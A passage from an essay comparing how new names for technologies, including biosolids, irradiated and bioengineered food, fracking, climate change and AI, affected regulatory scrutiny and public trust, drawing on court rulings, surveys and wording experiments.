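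The second criticism has some force, because the draft does not show how many farms resemble the ones it modelled. But a family living on such a farm needs to know its own risk, not the national average. *EPA Publishes Draft Risk Assessment for PFAS in Biosolids* (2025), from the state drinking water officials' association ASDWA, also noted that the calculations were "not conservative", since they did not add up exposure from several routes or chemicals. The EPA could have carried out the missing survey before giving new advice.

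The size of the problem is also in dispute. Save US Farms' *EPA Finalizes Voluntary PFAS Guidance for Sludge Fertilizer* (2026), summarising an article in Civil Eats, says that farmers apply biosolids to about 70 million acres a year. That cannot be right. The EPA estimates that 2.3 million dry metric tons go onto land annually, and a typical application is about three tons per acre:

2.3 million tons ÷ 3 tons per acre ≈ 0.8 million acres

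Even at one ton per acre, sludge would cover 2.3 million acres a year, less than 1% of fertilised American farmland. However, PFAS persist, so fields that farmers treated decades ago also matter, and the annual figure leaves out most of them.

The EPA announced the final guidance on 1 December 2026, according to Water Online's *New EPA Guidance Helps Clarify Risks And Provides Practical Approaches*. It had received more than 49,000 comments on the draft. The guidance sets no limit on PFAS in sludge. In the draft, the agency had suggested keeping biosolids away from drinking water sources and places where small children play, and using them on crops such as grain or corn for ethanol. It had also suggested that treatment plants look for industrial sources of PFAS. Yet in September the agency had withdrawn its guidance on PFAS in wastewater permits, and environmental groups warned that this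 would discourage regulators from restricting the chemicals at factories and landfills (Wallace, 2026, *EPA pulls guidance to address PFAS in wastewater permits*).

Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports whistleblowers, argued that the Clean Water Act requires binding limits (PEER's *Comments on EPA's "Draft Guidance for Reducing Risk from Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)"* (2026)). It also said almost every sample it had seen contained far more than 1 ppb of one or both chemicals. If the 2025 draft was roughly right, a limit that protected the most exposed families might rule out most biosolids on some kinds of farm. This helps explain why utilities fear such a limit and why some farmers want one.

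### The industry's case

Treated sludge releases nitrogen and phosphorus slowly, adds trace nutrients such as zinc, and helps soil hold water in a drought. Utilities also have to dispose of it somehow, and burning it may not destroy PFAS under normal operating conditions. Kramer writes that current data do not indicate widespread contamination of the national food supply from biosolids. The Food and Drug Administration rarely finds PFOA or PFOS in food sold in shops, except in fish.

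The industry also has a reasonable complaint about the old word. NEBRA notes that people also use "sludge" for dirty engine oil, spilled coal ash and pornography, and that two Pokémon characters are made of it. Anyone who pictures toxic waste will misjudge a material that a treatment plant has digested and tested. "Sludge" can suggest a hazard that is absent, as "nuclear" can in nuclear magnetic resonance.

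But sludge is only partly comparable to the scanner, which used no ionizing radiation. Treatment removes most of the germs from sludge but leaves many of the chemicals, and nobody had worked out the risk from hundreds of them. The name "biosolids" corrected the false impression that the material was raw sewage, but it could also lead people to believe wrongly that someone had checked it for everything that mattered.

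### How people respond to the two words

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing the words "sludge" and "biosolids". The closest is *Recycled or reclaimed?*, which tested two names for treated waste water. Americans who read about "recycled" water had 1.41 times the odds of accepting its direct use as those who read about "reclaimed" water, and were less likely to think it contained harmful ingredients. If half the people accepted reclaimed water, for example, that odds ratio would mean about 59% accepted recycled water. That is a substantial effect for one word, but it may not carry over to "biosolids", which is less familiar than either "recycled" or "reclaimed".

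Surveys suggest that experience with biosolids also affects how people view the risks. For *Biosolids in Western Canada*, researchers mailed 2,000 questionnaires to residents of two towns in British Columbia. People in Merritt, who had recent experience of sites where biosolids were spread, were less accepting of the risks than people in Kamloops. Fewer than a quarter replied in either town, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. *Factors influencing resident attitudes regarding the land application of biosolids* found that residents were more supportive when the media gave them less information. It recommended more accurate reporting, but the result also fits Lutz's joke about the mind going blank, and support that depends on people hearing little is not warranted trust.

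### Did the name reduce scrutiny?

The new name probably had little effect on federal regulators. EPA staff knew that biosolids came from sewage, and the agency's regulation still has "sewage sludge" in its title. Around 2012 the agency moved enforcement staff to problems it considered more urgent, but nothing in the audit suggests that managers did this because of the new name.

In Maine, paper mills also supplied sludge to farms, and industrial waste like theirs remains "sludge" in WEF's terminology. The unattractive name did not lead anyone to discover PFAS in time to save the dairy farm. The comparison is rough because paper mill waste and sewage come under different rules, but it suggests that weak monitoring was enough for the hazard to go unnoticed under either name.

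The name may have done more to reduce public scrutiny. The EPA's enforcement centre chose some of its inspections based on tips and complaints, and people are less likely to complain about a neighbour's field, or question a bag of compost, if they don't know what is in it. Nobody has measured how many complaints the new name prevented. About 20% of American sludge goes to the public, some of it through garden centres and hardware stores. Washington's water utility calls its product "Bloom" and supplies it to community gardens, including some in schools. Labels don't have to list the unregulated pollutants, and the auditors found that the EPA's website did not explain the uncertainty about them. American law requires labels on irradiated and many genetically modified foods, but not on crops grown with biosolids.

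The new name provoked some backlash. The activist John Stauber published *Toxic Sludge Is Good for You!* in 1995, and PR Watch was still calling "biosolids" an "Orwellian PR euphemism" in 2011. But the legislators in Maine and Connecticut acted because of contamination, and would have had the same reason to act if sludge had never been renamed.

PFAS would also have been easy to miss in 1993, when few laboratories were looking for them. The later delay is harder to excuse, because the EPA's review of studies up to 2015 had identified PFAS in biosolids, and the agency's first draft risk assessment came ten years after that. Throughout that time, the industry defined biosolids as sludge that met the 1993 standards. A truckload with 60 ppb of PFOS is too contaminated to spread under Virginia's new limit but still counts as biosolids under the federal rule.

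## Agriculture: who decides what irradiated and genetically modified food is called

Food companies have less freedom to rename their products than the American utilities that held a contest to rename sewage sludge. Federal law forbids misleading food labels and sometimes prescribes the exact words, so regulators, Congress and the courts have settled most disputes about what to call irradiated and genetically modified food. Irradiated food has kept the label it got in 1986, while genetically modified food got a new term, "bioengineered", whose legal definition left many products without a label.

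### Irradiated food

Processors irradiate food by exposing it to X-rays, a beam of electrons or gamma rays from a radioactive source. The radiation kills or weakens insects and microbes and can delay ripening. The food does not become radioactive, but the process uses ionizing radiation, so a label with the word "radiation" is accurate even if some shoppers take it to mean contamination.

In 1984 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to allow irradiation of several foods without any special label. It received more than 5,000 comments, many of them about labelling, and in 1986 it instead required packages to show a logo called the radura and either "Treated with radiation" or "Treated by irradiation". The agency reasoned that irradiated food may look like any other food, so shoppers who saw no label would assume it was unprocessed. Companies could also state the purpose of the treatment,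 such as "to control spoilage", if it was true. FDA's *Irradiation in the Production, Processing and Handling of Food* (2007), a proposal to change the label, recounts this history.

The legislators who negotiated a 1997 law on the FDA did not want any required statement about irradiation to look like a warning or "give rise to inappropriate anxiety". They told the agency to ask the public about other terms, which it did in 1999. Most of the roughly 5,550 comments favoured the existing label. Some commenters proposed "cold pasteurization" or "electronic pasteurization", and others objected that these phrases would only obscure what had happened to the food.

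Pasteurization usually means killing germs with heat, as dairies do with milk. The argument for "cold pasteurization" is that irradiation also kills germs, but without heat, and that shoppers care more about whether their meat is safe than about what equipment was used. The argument against it is that people who want to know about irradiation won't recognise it under that name. "Cold pasteurization" would have replaced the accurate word "irradiation", whereas the change to "MRI" dropped the misleading word "nuclear".

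In the summer of 2001, the FDA held focus groups in Maryland, Minnesota and California. Most participants were unsure whether irradiated food was safe and wanted to know more, but they did not see the existing label as a warning. Those who knew about irradiation saw the label as a good sign. Most participants found terms that used the word "pasteurization" misleading because they seemed to conceal something, and everyone wanted honest labels.

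Focus groups are small, and these did not compare wordings experimentally. The participants evidently knew what "cold pasteurization" was replacing, whereas a shopper who saw only that phrase on a packet might have accepted it without a thought. The groups are decent evidence of how people react once they recognise the euphemism, but we can infer little from them about how well it would have worked in shops.

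### Congress redefines "pasteurized"

Congress tried again in the farm law of May 2002, which included labelling provisions meant to promote acceptance, according to CIDRAP's *FDA may loosen labeling rules for irradiated foods* (2007). One provision let companies ask the FDA to approve other wording that was not misleading, and gave the agency 180 days to answer.

Another provision widened the meaning of "pasteurized". A company could now use the word for any safe process that was reasonably certain to destroy the most resistant dangerous microbes likely to be in the food, protected health at least as well as existing pasteurization, and remained effective for the product's shelf life. The company also had to send the FDA its data and wait 120 days for any objection. Congress had in effect defined pasteurization by its result instead of its method, so irradiated food could qualify.

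By April 2007 nobody had used the first provision to petition for another word. That month the FDA proposed a rule that would let companies label irradiated food "pasteurized" on those conditions and still petition to use other terms.

The rest of the proposal would have changed much more. Companies would have had to label irradiated food, with either the old word or a new one, only if irradiation had made a "material change" to its taste, texture, nutrition or use. The FDA gave the example of bananas, which ripen later when irradiated and so might still be too firm when the buyer wanted to make banana bread.

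Much of the dispute was about the word "material". The FDA had generally applied it to the properties of the food itself. For instance, the label on a margarine that is no longer suitable for frying must disclose that. In *CU comments on the FDA proposed changes to irradiation labeling*, Michael Hansen (2007) argued on behalf of Consumers Union that irradiation was also a material fact because people wanted to know about it. His position is closer to the FDA's reasoning in 1986, when it worried about what shoppers would assume if they saw no label, whether or not the food's properties had changed. The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, objected more to the new words, which it called an attempt to remove stigma and fool consumers.

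The FDA never adopted the proposal, so the 1986 label stayed in place. It is hard to tell how much that label has reduced the use of irradiation. The FDA cited a 2000 report by government auditors, which found that processors irradiated only 0.005% of the fruit and vegetables Americans ate, but 9.5% of the spices. An irradiated spice needs no label when it is an ingredient in another food, so many buyers never see the radura, which may have encouraged spice companies to use irradiation. But spices also tend to carry a lot of microbes, and they tolerate radiation better than lettuce does.

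The FDA also refused to rename high-fructose corn syrup, which had a poor reputation. In September 2010 the Corn Refiners Association asked to call it "corn sugar". The association had already launched a multi-million-dollar campaign to persuade people that the syrup and sugar were identical, and the Sugar Association went to court to stop the campaign, according to Agri-Pulse (2012). The FDA rejected the request in May 2012. *A Sweet Day for Sugar*, by the lawyer Ricardo Carvajal (2012), lists the agency's reasons. One was that sugar is a dry crystal and syrup is a liquid. Another was that "corn sugar" had meant dextrose for more than thirty years, and some people who cannot tolerate fructose use dextrose instead, so the new name could have led them to eat fructose by mistake. The refiners' president, Audrae Erickson (2012), complained in *Statement of Audrae Erickson, President, Corn Refiners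 Association* that the agency had relied on "narrow, technical grounds" and had not disputed that the syrup was nutritionally the same as other sugars. Even if she was right about nutrition, the risk to people who cannot tolerate fructose was a good reason to refuse.

### From "GMO" to "bioengineered"

Genetically modified food had no compulsory federal label until 2016. That July, Vermont began enforcing its own labelling law, and Congress passed a national law that overrode it. The national law required the Secretary of Agriculture to write a "National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard" within two years. At the time, shops and food companies used the terms "genetically engineered", "genetically modified organism" and "GMO".

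Congress used the word "bioengineered" but allowed "any similar term" that the secretary of agriculture approved, so the Department of Agriculture (USDA) could have chosen "GMO". The department received about 14,000 comments on its draft rule and in December 2018 chose "bioengineered" alone. Companies may also print "GMO", but that does not satisfy the law. Officials conceded that the other terms were more familiar and promised to educate the public about the new one. They defended it as the word Congress had used and an accurate description of the technology, and said a single term would avoid confusion. They did not argue that it would frighten people less, although companies selling the food have an obvious reason to want that.

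Under the law, a food is bioengineered if it "contains" genetic material that somebody has modified with laboratory techniques for recombining DNA, and if the same change could not come from conventional breeding or occur in nature. The rule became fully compulsory in January 2022. Together, the law and the rule left out several kinds of food that a shopper trying to avoid genetic modification might want to know about:

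- refined products such as sugar and corn oil, if the modified genetic material is no longer detectable
- meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate bioengineered feed, if the feed is the only reason to label them
- food from restaurants and from very small manufacturers
- ingredients with up to 5% bioengineered material that got in by accident or unavoidably, for example through pollen from a neighbouring field
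- possibly, food that scientists have modified by newer methods such as gene editing, which the department left for later decisions

The first exclusion probably mattered most in an ordinary supermarket. Chips and sodas are often made with highly refined corn oil or sugar (Zimmerman, 2026, *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*).

Congress changed both the word on the label and the definition of which foods need one. Suppose one company sells canned sweetcorn from a genetically engineered variety, and another sells soda sweetened with sugar from genetically engineered beets. Vermont's law would have required the phrase "produced with genetic engineering" on both cans. Under the federal law, the sweetcorn is labeled "bioengineered", but the soda needs no label because refining removes the beet's DNA until standard tests cannot find it. The sugar refiner does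 not have to test each batch. Once it has validated its refining process, it only needs to keep records showing that it still follows that process.

The same rule changed the word used for the sweetcorn and left the soda outside the labeling requirement. A researcher who later found shoppers less worried about genetically modified soda might credit the friendlier word, even though the soda's label had shown them neither word.

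Federal law requires labels for "bioengineered" food, but it bars states from requiring labels for "genetically engineered" food, which USDA regards as a broader class. If gene-edited food turns out to be outside the federal definition of "bioengineered", states still cannot require a label for it. Britain's Department of Health had likewise used a definition to keep mitochondrial donation outside "genetic modification".

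Enforcement is also fairly mild. USDA can audit a company's records, but the law gives it no power to recall food because of a missing label.

### The word survives in court, the exclusion does not

In July 2020 retailers and campaign organisations, including the Natural Grocers chain and the Center for Food Safety, sued USDA. They challenged the word "bioengineered", the exclusion of refined food, and two rules that let companies make the disclosure by QR code or text message. The American Farm Bureau Federation and sugar-beet growers and processors joined the case on the government's side. In September 2022 the district court rejected the first two challenges. It found the two digital rules unlawful but left them in force while the department reconsidered them.

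The plaintiffs appealed. On 31 October 2025, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled unanimously in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*, in an opinion by Judge Daniel Collins (2025).

The plaintiffs lost their challenge to the word "bioengineered." They had argued that "GMO" and "genetically engineered" were more familiar, and members of the Center for Food Safety had declared that they found "bioengineered" confusing. Collins accepted the department's answer that the familiar terms might cover more techniques than the legal definition does. He had to decide only whether officials had made a reasonable choice and explained it, not whether "bioengineered" was the clearest word.

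That is a fair legal result, but the accuracy argument is weaker outside court. "Bioengineered" is the more precise term only for people who know how Congress defined it. Other shoppers will probably either treat it as another word for "GMO" or not recognise it.

On refined food, the plaintiffs mostly won. USDA had argued that a food contains no modified genetic material if none can be detected. Collins replied that a substance can be present even when a particular test can't find it. USDA acknowledged in its rule that some tests are not sensitive enough, but it never specified how sensitive a test had to be. The rule also seemed to let a refiner keep relying on an old validation after someone invented a better test.

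But the court refused to order labels on all refined food. Another part of the law requires the secretary to decide how much bioengineered material a food must contain to count as bioengineered. The department could therefore exempt refined food again by setting a minimum amount, if it used this power openly and gave reasons.

The ruling on digital disclosure concerned QR codes, which Congress had allowed companies to use while ordering a study of whether shoppers could use them. The consulting firm Deloitte did the study, and the secretary concluded from it that shoppers would not have adequate access to the disclosure under ordinary shopping conditions. The department kept the codes anyway and added text messages as another option for companies. The district court had held that the department should have fixed the QR option, for example by adding text-message instructions beside the code.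 The Ninth Circuit told the district court to strike down both rules, with enough notice for companies to redesign their packaging.

The text required beside a QR code, "Scan here for more food information", contains neither "GMO" nor "bioengineered". On those packets, the choice between the two words could affect only people who scanned the code or called the telephone number printed nearby.

On 3 August 2026 the district court ruled that the exclusion for undetectable material and both digital rules will end on 1 January 2028, refusing the government's request for another year on the digital rules. Zimmerman's report that chips, sodas and similar products can no longer be exempt goes too far. Wiley Rein's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the government's brief called the mistake about refined food minor and argued that USDA "could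 adopt the same rule on remand". In August, USDA was planning to propose a new definition within weeks and new digital rules in the spring of 2027, according to the same law firm's *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline*. Companies can follow the existing rules until 2028, so refined food will have gone without a compulsory federal label for more than eleven years after Congress passed the law.

### Vermont's plain labels

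People who want a softer name usually assume that a plain one will frighten customers. Many scientific organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, opposed compulsory labels for genetically engineered food, and a common worry was that shoppers would read them as warnings. The opposite view, explained in The Conversation (2018), was that labels give people a sense of control. Vermont's labelling law made it possible to test these two views.

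Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared attitudes in Vermont, the only state to have put compulsory labels into effect, with those in the country as a whole. They combined Kolodinsky's surveys of Vermonters before and after the law took effect with Lusk's monthly national surveys about food. The surveys used five-point scales and covered more than 7,800 people from 2014 to 2017. Kolodinsky and Lusk used difference in differences, as in the study of BP's petrol stations, and controlled for demographics. They estimated that the labels reduced opposition to genetically engineered food by 19%.

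Opposition fell significantly in Vermont while it kept rising nationally, according to Alliance for Science (2018). Part of the 19% reflects the national rise, which Vermont seems to have avoided, so opposition among Vermonters fell by less than that figure suggests.

The result surprised Lusk, who had expected labels to work as a warning. He suggested to Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, that people saw the labels on brands they already trusted and concluded that the ingredients must be all right. Labels may also have given shoppers a sense of control, since people usually worry less about a hazard they can avoid than one somebody else has chosen for them. Shoppers may also have learned from the labels that they had been eating these ingredients for years without noticing any harm. Or perhaps the campaigners stopped talking about the subject after they won their law.

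The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for warranted trust. If control explains the fall, people were responding to something real, since a label does let them refuse the product. If Lusk's guess is right, they had extended their trust in a soup company to a technology without learning anything new about its safety.

There are several reasons not to put much weight on the exact figure. The two surveys asked different questions. Purdue University's *Ag economists* reports that Vermonters rated their support for or opposition to the technology, while the national sample rated their concern about it. A person can become more concerned without becoming more opposed. The estimate also assumes that, without labels, the two sets of answers would have moved in parallel, which is harder to defend when they measure different attitudes. Only one state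 had the labels, so anything else that happened in Vermont around July 2016 could have affected the result.

Some large companies, including General Mills and Campbell's, also labeled their products outside Vermont, which probably biases the estimate in the other direction. If labels reassure people, they would have reassured some of the national sample too, and the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

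Kolodinsky concluded that "simple disclosure labels will not scare consumers away". This is a little strong, because the evidence comes from one state and the survey measured opinions rather than purchases. But the study makes it hard to argue that a plain label must cause a panic. Vermont had long been a centre of opposition to genetically modified food, and opposition fell there even though the labels used the words "genetic engineering".

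### The word or the definition?

The legal definition mattered more than the word "bioengineered". The word could not have misled or reassured a shopper looking at the can of soda, because it was not on the can. If the plaintiffs had won only on the word, the sweetcorn would have got a more familiar label and the soda would still have had none. Their victory on refined food could put labels on products that never had to carry a federal one, although USDA may still prevent that by setting a minimum amount.

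The same was true of the FDA's proposal for irradiated food. Its material-change test would have removed the label from many foods whatever word the agency approved, though critics had good reason to dislike "pasteurized".

The word still matters to shoppers who look for "GMO" on sweetcorn and do not recognise "bioengineered" as its replacement. The plaintiffs found a few such shoppers, and it is unclear how many more there are. Vermont's experience suggests that USDA could have spared them the confusion with little harm to the industry, since the plain wording there did not put people off the technology.

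## What the six cases and wording experiments predict

The legal definition of bioengineered food mattered more than the word "bioengineered". One case is weak evidence, so the table below compares it with the other five.

| New name | Who chose it | Was the feared hazard real? | Did the rules change too? | Scrutiny | Trust | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, for nuclear magnetic resonance | American radiologists | No, the scan uses no ionizing radiation | Yes, but five years later and for every scanner | No visible effect | Warranted on radiation, less so on magnets | Slight, from specialists |
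| Mitochondrial donation, for "three-parent babies" | British health officials | Partly: children inherit the change, and its long-term effects are uncertain | Yes, Parliament legalised it and ministers redefined "genetic modification" | Close: a regulator approves each patient | Fairly well founded, though results came late | Some, over the definition |
| Sellafield, for Windscale | BNFL, the state-owned operator | Yes | No | Grew after new incidents | No visible gain | Mild |
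| "Beyond petroleum", for BP | BP, with a design firm | Yes | No | No visible effect on prosecutors or courts | Rose further than BP's record justified | Plenty of mockery, at little measurable cost |
| Biosolids, for sewage sludge | The utilities' professional association | Partly: treatment kills most germs but leaves many chemicals | Yes, a federal rule followed in 1993 | Little effect on regulators, perhaps less from the public | Nobody measured it, and required tests missed PFAS | Some, from activists |
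| "Bioengineered", for "GMO" | Congress and USDA | Little evidence that eating it does harm | Yes, the definition left out refined food | Fewer labels | Nobody measured it | A lawsuit, which failed against the word |

There is no good evidence in any of the six cases that regulators relaxed their scrutiny because of a new name. Unlike the public, they had statutes and files that identified what they were dealing with. If a new name reduced scrutiny anywhere, it was probably among people living near fields spread with biosolids.

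Every new name provoked some backlash, but opponents never clearly forced anybody to drop a name or reverse the decision behind it.

Who chose the name also matters less than one might expect, because most of the choosers wanted the public to accept something. Radiologists stood to gain from "MRI", and BNFL from "Sellafield", but the radiologists were removing a misunderstanding, while BNFL was renaming a site that had had a fire and several leaks.

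### "Fracking" and "climate change"

Wording experiments are a useful check on the case histories, and several have tested the word "fracking". Energy companies release oil and gas from shale by pumping fluid into the rock at high pressure. An industry journal was already calling this "fracking" in 1953, long before opponents took up the word. Clarke, Hart and colleagues (2015), in *Public opinion on energy development*, surveyed 1,000 Americans, asking some about "fracking" and others about "shale oil or gas development". People supported the process more under the longer name. The two names also brought different first thoughts to mind, which helped explain the difference in support. The researchers who studied stigma in Nevada had expected names to work this way.

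*Public perceptions of shale gas in the UK* (McNally, Howley and Cotton, 2018) found much lower support for "fracking" than for a plain description of it, "using hydraulic pressure to extract natural gas from the ground". But Stoutenborough and colleagues found no significant difference in another competent experiment, in the US, and it isn't clear why the results disagree.

Researchers have tested the names for climate change more often, over a longer period. In 2002 the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised George W. Bush's administration to say "climate change" because "global warming" sounded more frightening. *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) describes a 2009 survey in which 2,261 Americans were asked about one term or the other. Of those who read "climate change", 74.0% at least leaned towards thinking it was happening, compared with 67.7%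 of those who read "global warming". Republicans accounted for most of the gap, with 60.2% for "climate change" and 44.0% for "global warming", while Democrats answered almost identically for both. The name Luntz recommended as less frightening therefore also made Republicans more likely to believe the problem existed.

The two questions differed in more than the name, however. In one, the world's temperature may have been "changing", and in the other it may have been "going up". Somebody who rejects the second statement can easily accept the first. Schuldt and other colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012, and in 2016 they removed this difference by asking only whether climate change, or global warming, was really happening. Most of the gap remained. A later replication by Soutter and Mõttus, which returned to the original questions, found almost no gap.

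| Survey | Country | People | Believed in "climate change" | Believed in "global warming" | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | US | 2,261 | 74.0% | 67.7% | 6.3 |
| 2012 | US | 2,041 | 69.9% | 62.0% | 7.9 |
| 2016 | US | 1,450 | 85.8% | 80.9% | 4.9 |
| Published 2020 | US, UK and Australia | 5,717 | 88.8% | 88.0% | 0.8 |

The 2016 survey used different answer options, so only the gaps are comparable. In the last survey, the name made no significant difference in any of the three countries, or among conservatives. The Psychologist's *Researchers once found that people believe in "climate change"* (2020) suggests that people hold on to their opinions more firmly once an issue becomes political. The meanings of the terms may also have changed since 2009. But in a 2021 telephone survey of about 30,000 people in 30 European countries, slightly more believed in "climate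 change" than in "global warming", although the name made no difference to how worried they were.

Some campaigners have since tried stronger terms. *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra, 2024) compared five terms in a survey of 5,137 Americans (The Conversation, *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change*, 2024). Grist reports that about 70% said they were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", compared with 65% for "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" and 48% for "climate justice". The newer terms did not increase people's sense of urgency or their support for climate policies either. Bruine de Bruin told the USC Price School, "It's harder to feel concern about something you're not sure you've heard of."

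Her explanation also fits "biosolids", even though the utilities wanted to reduce concern and the climate campaigners wanted to raise it. It may not fully explain the figure for "climate justice", which refers to a political demand as much as a hazard.

Goldwert and colleagues found that the term used for climate change did not affect people's willingness to act on it (*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, 2024). They ran two experiments with 6,132 participants, the first of them in 63 countries.

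### Names for AI systems

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, found larger effects. They asked 622 people, most of them British, to read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system rated his performance by analysing recordings of his customer calls. The system's name varied between readers, and some read that a human manager did the rating instead. Readers then rated how much they trusted the evaluation from 1 to 7.

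Trust averaged 2.48 for "artificial intelligence", 2.66 for "computer program", 3.06 for "algorithm" and 3.67 for "sophisticated statistical model". The lowest and highest differ by about one standard deviation, which is a lot for a change of name. But only 40 to 48 people read each version, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The order changed when the system gave Chris a maintenance job in a factory instead. "Computer program" did best of these four, at 5.28, and "sophisticated statistical model" did worst, at 4.60. "Artificial intelligence" scored 4.94, 2.46 points higher than when the system judged Chris's work. Changing the task made about twice as much difference as the largest gap between any two names.

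In a separate experiment, Langer and colleagues asked 397 people how well systems would perform 13 tasks compared with humans. They compared "artificial intelligence" with nine other names for the systems, and none of the nine led to significantly different answers. All these results date from before ChatGPT, when most people knew less about AI and had to rely more on the name.

More recent experiments have mostly tested descriptions of AI rather than names for it. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious products. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust a product when its description made it sound human.

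*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested longer texts on 815 Americans, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read, for example, that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including views on job losses, loss of human control and safety testing. When they combined the results for language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

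The remaining 97 of the 815 participants read articles about the dangers of AI instead, and two of their opinions clearly changed. They thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that safety tests work. Hou and colleagues calculated that the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views on AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, was 37 for safety testing. Participants' views on losing control of AI did not clearly change, even though the articles warned of catastrophe.

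The experiment suggests that the content of what people read about AI affects them more than its style. The comparison slightly favours content, because the researchers tested style by editing phrases in neutral articles but chose the alarming articles for their content. They also had no control group for the alarming articles, so some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. According to Hou and colleagues, a 2025 study by Dorsch and Deroy labelled AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable" and found no overall effect on people's judgments. Of these experiments, that study came closest to testing an evaluative name for AI.

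### Why a survey effect may not last

Each participant in a wording experiment sees only one name, but in public debate people usually hear the rival name too, often from someone promoting it. British newspapers kept using the phrase "three-parent babies" throughout the debate on mitochondrial donation, and even ministers wrote "Sellafield (formerly Windscale)". An experiment that showed half its participants only the new name would have tested it under conditions that never existed in Britain.

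Langer and colleagues point out that participants in many studies also learn almost nothing about the system except its name, so they have to judge by that. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year has better grounds for an opinion.

Wording that changes one survey answer also may not change another. The European survey found that wording had a small effect on whether people believed in climate change and none on how much they worried about it. A company or government that renames something usually wants people to buy it, vote for it or stop objecting to it, and few of these experiments measured outcomes like these.

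Repetition could make an effect larger, however. Hou and colleagues tested a single reading session and warn that years of exposure might do more. BP's advertising ran for most of a decade and seems to have protected prices at its petrol stations after the Gulf spill. But the advertising used pictures and claims as well as the slogan, so this is weak evidence about names.

### Six predictions

The cases and experiments support six predictions, some much better than others. The numbers in these predictions are rough judgments of what would count as a clear failure.

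1. A name that removes a false fear will last. "MRI" is the only case of the six that fits completely, after forty years in use. The new Japanese term for schizophrenia gives partial support, since it helped doctors talk to patients but did not stop newspapers linking the illness with crime. This prediction fails if a name that corrected a plain misunderstanding becomes as frightening as the old one within ten years, without any new harm.

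2. A new name for something really hazardous will get a bad reputation when serious harm becomes public. People often say that the old stigma simply moves to the new name, but Sellafield seems to have earned most of its reputation through new incidents. The harm probably has to be large and well known, because a third of Americans still considered BP green three years after the explosion at Texas City. To refute this, researchers would have to find, a year after a major accident that the public blamed on the technology, that the new name still caused clearly less worry than the old one.

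3. Critics will hold the owner of an evaluative name to it, but the name alone will not cost the owner much. It would be too simple to predict that the public judges such a name by the owner's conduct. Campaigners did this to BP from the first day, while many customers apparently gave the company the benefit of the doubt. Critics can do more with a pledge that has a number and a date, such as BP's promise to cut its output. The prediction is wrong if a company with an evaluative name loses clearly more customers, contracts or public support than a plainly named rival after a similar failure.

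4. Changing a definition will affect official scrutiny more than changing a word. This is the best supported of the six. Definitions decided which foods needed a label and whether American clinics could try mitochondrial donation. A counterexample would be a regulator that kept the same powers, duties and budget but inspected much less after a change of word, while similar regulators did not.

5. Where people already have firm opinions, a new name will change their answers by a few percentage points at most. An unfamiliar name may slightly reduce concern, even if somebody chose it to sound dramatic. A good test would be an experiment on a representative sample that asks the same people again a month later. If the new name changes concern or support by more than ten points and the difference is still there, the prediction fails. That is possible, since the gap among Republicans in 2009 was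 16 points, although the extra difference between the questions may have enlarged it.

6. Public trust will match safety more closely where an independent body can inspect, refuse permission and publish what it finds. Part of this follows from the definition of warranted trust. What remains uncertain is whether the public pays attention to the evidence that such a body publishes. Formal powers are not enough, as the EPA's thin oversight of sludge shows. At Sellafield, which had inspectors with real powers, the public learned of the 1983 discharge from Greenpeace divers. The prediction fails if trust follows the safety record just as closely in comparable industries or countries that have no such body.

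### Limits

All six cases are British or American, and all are well documented, so they probably overrepresent disputes. Many other new names may have covered a real hazard for decades without anybody writing about them, because no accident happened or nobody traced the harm. Such names would count against the second prediction, or at least show how long it can take to come true.

The outcomes in these cases also had several causes. The rules changed in four of them, and the owners in the other two had serious accidents or leaks after the renaming. This makes the fourth prediction look stronger than it may be, since a legal change is easier to notice than thousands of people paying slightly less attention. The predictions were also written after the outcomes were known, so the same cases cannot test them. The names for advanced AI can partly test them, but the US government has used "Super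 Intelligence" for only about three months, which is too short to show whether a name lasts.

AI differs from the six technologies in ways that could matter. An MRI scanner still works on the principle it used in 1984, so forty years of scans are some evidence of how safe the next one will be. Frontier AI models change quickly, so a good safety record for one is weaker evidence about its successor.

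Any new name also has to compete with "artificial intelligence", which dates from 1956, and with product names such as ChatGPT. Herbert Simon wrote of "artificial intelligence" in 1969 that "it may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it" (quoted in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn*, 2026).

The American public was already worried before its government adopted a new name. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with representative samples and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. The size of the gap depended a good deal on the questions and answer options. In Pew's survey, 9% of Americans said they were more excited than concerned about AI, while in Quinnipiac University's, 34% said it would do more good than harm. Pew had offered a middle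 answer, which 37% chose.

Roser also reports that concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in Pew's 2021 survey and by more than five to one in 2026. Pew reports the answers as one trend, but some of the change could come from the wording, because in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and introduced the question with a short definition.

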